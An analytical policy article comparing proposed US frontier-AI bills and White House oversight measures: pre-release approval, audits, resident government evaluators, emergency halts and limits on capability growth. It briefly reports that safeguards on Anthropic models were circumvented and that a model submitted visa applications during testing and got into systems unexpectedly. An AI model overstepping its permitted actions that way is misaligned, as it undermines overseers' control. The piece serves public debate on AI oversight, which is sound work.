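In November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte isn't a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The change may make Republican support harder to win, and it could also lose the bill some Democratic support. Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the July bill as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

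Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release that Targeted News Service republished. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, but they haven't introduced it. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills.

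The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't become law by then lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

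### How the bills divide the work

Entries marked "July" come from the text that Trahan and Obernolte introduced that month, and the revision may have changed them. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover.

| Bill | Who defines covered models | Who sets safety standards | Who tests | What applies before the rules exist | Who can halt a model | Guards against capture and drift |
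|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Congress: 10^26 training operations, with more duties for richer developers (July) | Developers, since there are no binding federal standards | Independent verification organizations | State laws | Secretary of Commerce (July) | Stronger state laws remain; yearly GAO report on auditors' independence (July) |
| MONITOR Act | – | New Commerce regulator | Independent verification organizations | State laws | The government, by refusing approval | Stronger state laws remain |
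| SAFE AI Act, draft | – | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | State laws and emergency orders; most duties wait 18 months | Secretary of Commerce | Stronger state laws remain; developers are liable to outsiders; testers don't depend on developers' fees |

Under all three bills, state laws are the main protection against drift in the federal rules. If a new Secretary of Commerce weakened those rules, California could still enforce SB 53. But this protection depends on how strong the state laws are, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act stops anyone from building a dangerous model.

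FRONTIER's July text did little to keep the regulator stable. It created an Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and provided no money. It also appears to have let the regulator raise the computation threshold but not lower it, whereas the federal limit on lead in children's products can only be lowered.

### Permission, audits and resident evaluators

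MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If a developer finished a model on June 1 and the regulator needed 90 days to judge it, the public would get the model on August 30 at the earliest. Under FRONTIER, the developer could start selling it on June 1, and millions of people may rely on it by the time the regulator objects. A slow regulator would therefore delay developers' sales under MONITOR, but under FRONTIER it would give them more time to sell before any objection.

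However, approval for release may not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer could use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which is what people who fear superintelligence worry about most.

FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version required large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. The largest, roughly five companies, also needed a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. This version is close to SB 53 with outside audits added, and like SB 53, it lets each company decide what its framework contains.

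The July emergency power was much stronger. If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal required a new finding. Fines could reach $10 million per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a 90-day order could owe $900 million. But the Secretary never had to use this power. Every frontier developer had to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, who had no duty to pass them on, and only the verifiers of the largest developers had to refer a danger for a possible order.

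The earlier version of the bill also made this the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. If the revised bill keeps that clause, the White House would lose discretion it now uses. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR, by contrast, would turn the White House's current practice into law.

SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators wouldn't lose a customer by failing a model, which avoids the central problem with verifiers paid by developers.

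An AI regulator's staff could grow too close to the people they watch. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners working inside the largest banks before the 2008 crisis, and a review it commissioned in 2009 found that they had become too deferential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, normally moves them to a different post after seven years. An AI regulator could do the same, but each move would take away someone who had spent years learning how one company's systems work.

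SAFE AI also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI already raises this question. The suit concerns a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the AI's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. A statute that imposed this liability would keep some pressure on developers even if CAISI did nothing.

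### "Bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities"

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The bill would let CAISI require developers to specify and adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to inputs, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

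The word "specify" leaves some doubt about whether CAISI or each developer chooses the limit. If each developer proposes its own limit and CAISI merely accepts it, the clause would work much like the EU's code of practice, in which companies set their own acceptable level of risk. If CAISI instead set the limit itself, for example by announcing that no developer's models may become more than twice as capable in a year, it would still have to write most of the rule.

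CAISI would need to choose how to measure capability, which has no natural unit. Suppose it uses a test of 1,000 AI research tasks, and a developer's best model completes 550 of them. A year later the developer has a model that completes 880. If CAISI counts tasks completed, the new model is 1.6 times as capable, which is less than twice and therefore legal. No later model could break the rule either, because twice 550 is more than the 1,000 tasks in the test.

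If CAISI counts failures, the new model is 3.75 times as reliable, because failures have dropped from 450 to 120. In that case the developer has broken the law, because it should have stopped at 225 failures, or 775 completed tasks.

Both measures are legitimate. AI researchers usually report the share of tasks completed, while safety engineers often count failures, which matter more when a model works alone for a long time. Suppose a job takes ten steps, each as hard as a task on the test, and one mistake ruins it. The old model would finish such a job about once in 400 attempts (0.55^10) and the new one more than a quarter of the time (0.88^10), which makes the new model about 110 times as capable by that measure.

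The period the limit covers matters almost as much. A limit of one halving in failures per calendar year would let a developer halve them in December and again in January. If the limit applied to each new release, a developer with four releases a year could go from 450 failures to about 28 within a year.

CAISI must also choose a starting point. If every developer starts from its own best model, a company with 800 failures could cut them to 400 in the same year that its rival goes from 450 to 225. The rule would protect the leader's position, and the leader might lobby for it. Starting everyone from the best model in the industry would let the others catch up, but a company far behind could make a huge jump without breaking any limit.

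Government evaluators could run the test themselves under SAFE AI. They would still have to decide how long a model may work on each task, which software tools it gets and how many attempts count. A developer would want a high score for its starting model and a low score for its next one, so CAISI would have to check whether the developer put more effort into the first test than the second.

Developers would ask for exemptions for defense work, security research and models they use only internally. Exempting internal models would defeat much of the clause's purpose, because automated AI research takes place inside the company.

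Two versions of the rule, both announced as "no more than double in a year", could look like this:

| Decision | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Failures on the test | Tasks completed on the same test |
| Period | Any 12 months | Each new release |
| Models | Every important version, including internal ones | Released models |
| Tester | Government evaluators, with the best available tools | The developer, with standard settings |
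| Exceptions | Only with written approval | Internal research and defense |
| Most tasks a developer starting at 550 may complete after one year | 775 | 1,000 |

Both versions seem to fit the wording of the clause, and a judge would struggle to say which one Congress meant. CAISI's engineers could reasonably prefer the loose one because it is cheaper to run, uses a familiar measure and intrudes less on companies.

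CAISI could avoid some of these disputes by limiting inputs, because counting training operations is much easier than measuring ability. But if better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a developer that also doubled its computation each year would get the equivalent of a fourfold increase each year, or a 64-fold increase after three years.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, might help CAISI choose. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track trends in capability and how much AI systems do research on their own successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. So part of the industry wants the government to be able to limit the pace,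 although its members might disagree sharply about where the limit should start.

### The 18-month wait

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on March 1, 2027, they would take effect on September 1, 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

CAISI might well need the time. If it had to use ordinary rulemaking, the waiting periods alone could take 300 days, leaving about eight months to design a test, recruit evaluators and write the draft. Meanwhile the models would keep improving. If failures on the 1,000-task test halved every six months, a developer whose model failed 450 tasks in March 2027 would have a model that failed about 56 when the limit began, and the limit would be measured from that level. Developers would also have a reason to hurry, since every gain before the start date would raise the starting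 point for later growth.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The power would suit a model that had escaped onto the internet, but it is a poor substitute for a growth limit, because ten models in a row could each be slightly better at AI research than the last without any of them looking like an emergency.

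The growth clause also allows CAISI to act but doesn't appear to require it to. An administration that wanted faster progress could leave the power unused, and nobody could sue it for failing to perform a mandatory duty. Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, promised in 2025 that safety standards would no longer limit innovators.

### What the White House already asks for

The executive branch has been supervising frontier models without any of these bills. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. It also reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to require export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their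 safeguards. The department can impose this requirement by letter to a single company, without publishing a draft rule or taking public comments.

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described uncertainty in July over how the review worked, which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary. The administration still hadn't published the framework in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks who has seen its terms and whether they stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

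Secret terms make influence almost impossible to study, because researchers have neither a draft nor a final version to compare, and a company that had won a favorable definition would have no reason to mention it.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceX in later statements) signed an accord with the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, staff with enough authority to run those controls, outside assessments and review by an independent board committee. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in the same appearance, doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models.

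Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force that oversees the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

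On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
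| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

The companies therefore have four weeks to find an auditor, who may start a month before the audit standards exist. Each company will write its own standards. The agreement sets no date for finishing an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the stated purpose of the controls, which is to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That purpose covers last summer's incidents better than it covers a gradual approach to superintelligence.

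The accord is faster than SAFE AI. The companies should have auditors and basic controls within about four months of signing it, while most of SAFE AI's duties would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. If the first audits turn up serious problems, the next Congress will also have better evidence for writing a law. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient, and the task force can easily drop the deadlines it set.

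### Too much discretion or too little force

The texts of MONITOR and SAFE AI are only days old, so the most detailed criticism concerns earlier drafts and similar plans. Khan, writing about OpenAI's proposed framework, warns that a requirement to pass a government assessment "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". The same applies to MONITOR, because a regulator with too few staff to keep up with new models must either delay releases or approve models it hasn't properly examined, and developers will press for approval.

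Khan also points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still lacks a settled definition of an incident. FRONTIER's July text carried a similar risk because it required reports within 72 hours but left most of their contents to later regulations. It also gave officials no power to demand documents if a report was vague.

Some people object to discretion because they distrust the officials who would have it. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim considers much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act because it built a system of audits "rather than micromanaging model development". On that view, a government limit on how fast models may improve would go much too far.

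Other critics want more binding rules. Hashim and colleagues rank FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three bills because it lacks federal standards. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded to the September accord by calling for strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers. SAFE AI comes closest to what he wants, with its liability rules and its power over the pace of development.

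SAFE AI's growth clause is open to both complaints, because it gives CAISI enough power to stop a company's research for most of a year but doesn't require CAISI to use that power. Congress could fix much of this by writing a temporary limit into the bill, for instance that no developer may more than double its largest training run in any 12 months until CAISI sets a better rule. Developers would then have a reason to want CAISI to finish its rule, and the public would have a number to hold CAISI to. The limit would be crude, and it would still allow capabilities to grow to well over double, but it could apply from the day the President signed the law.
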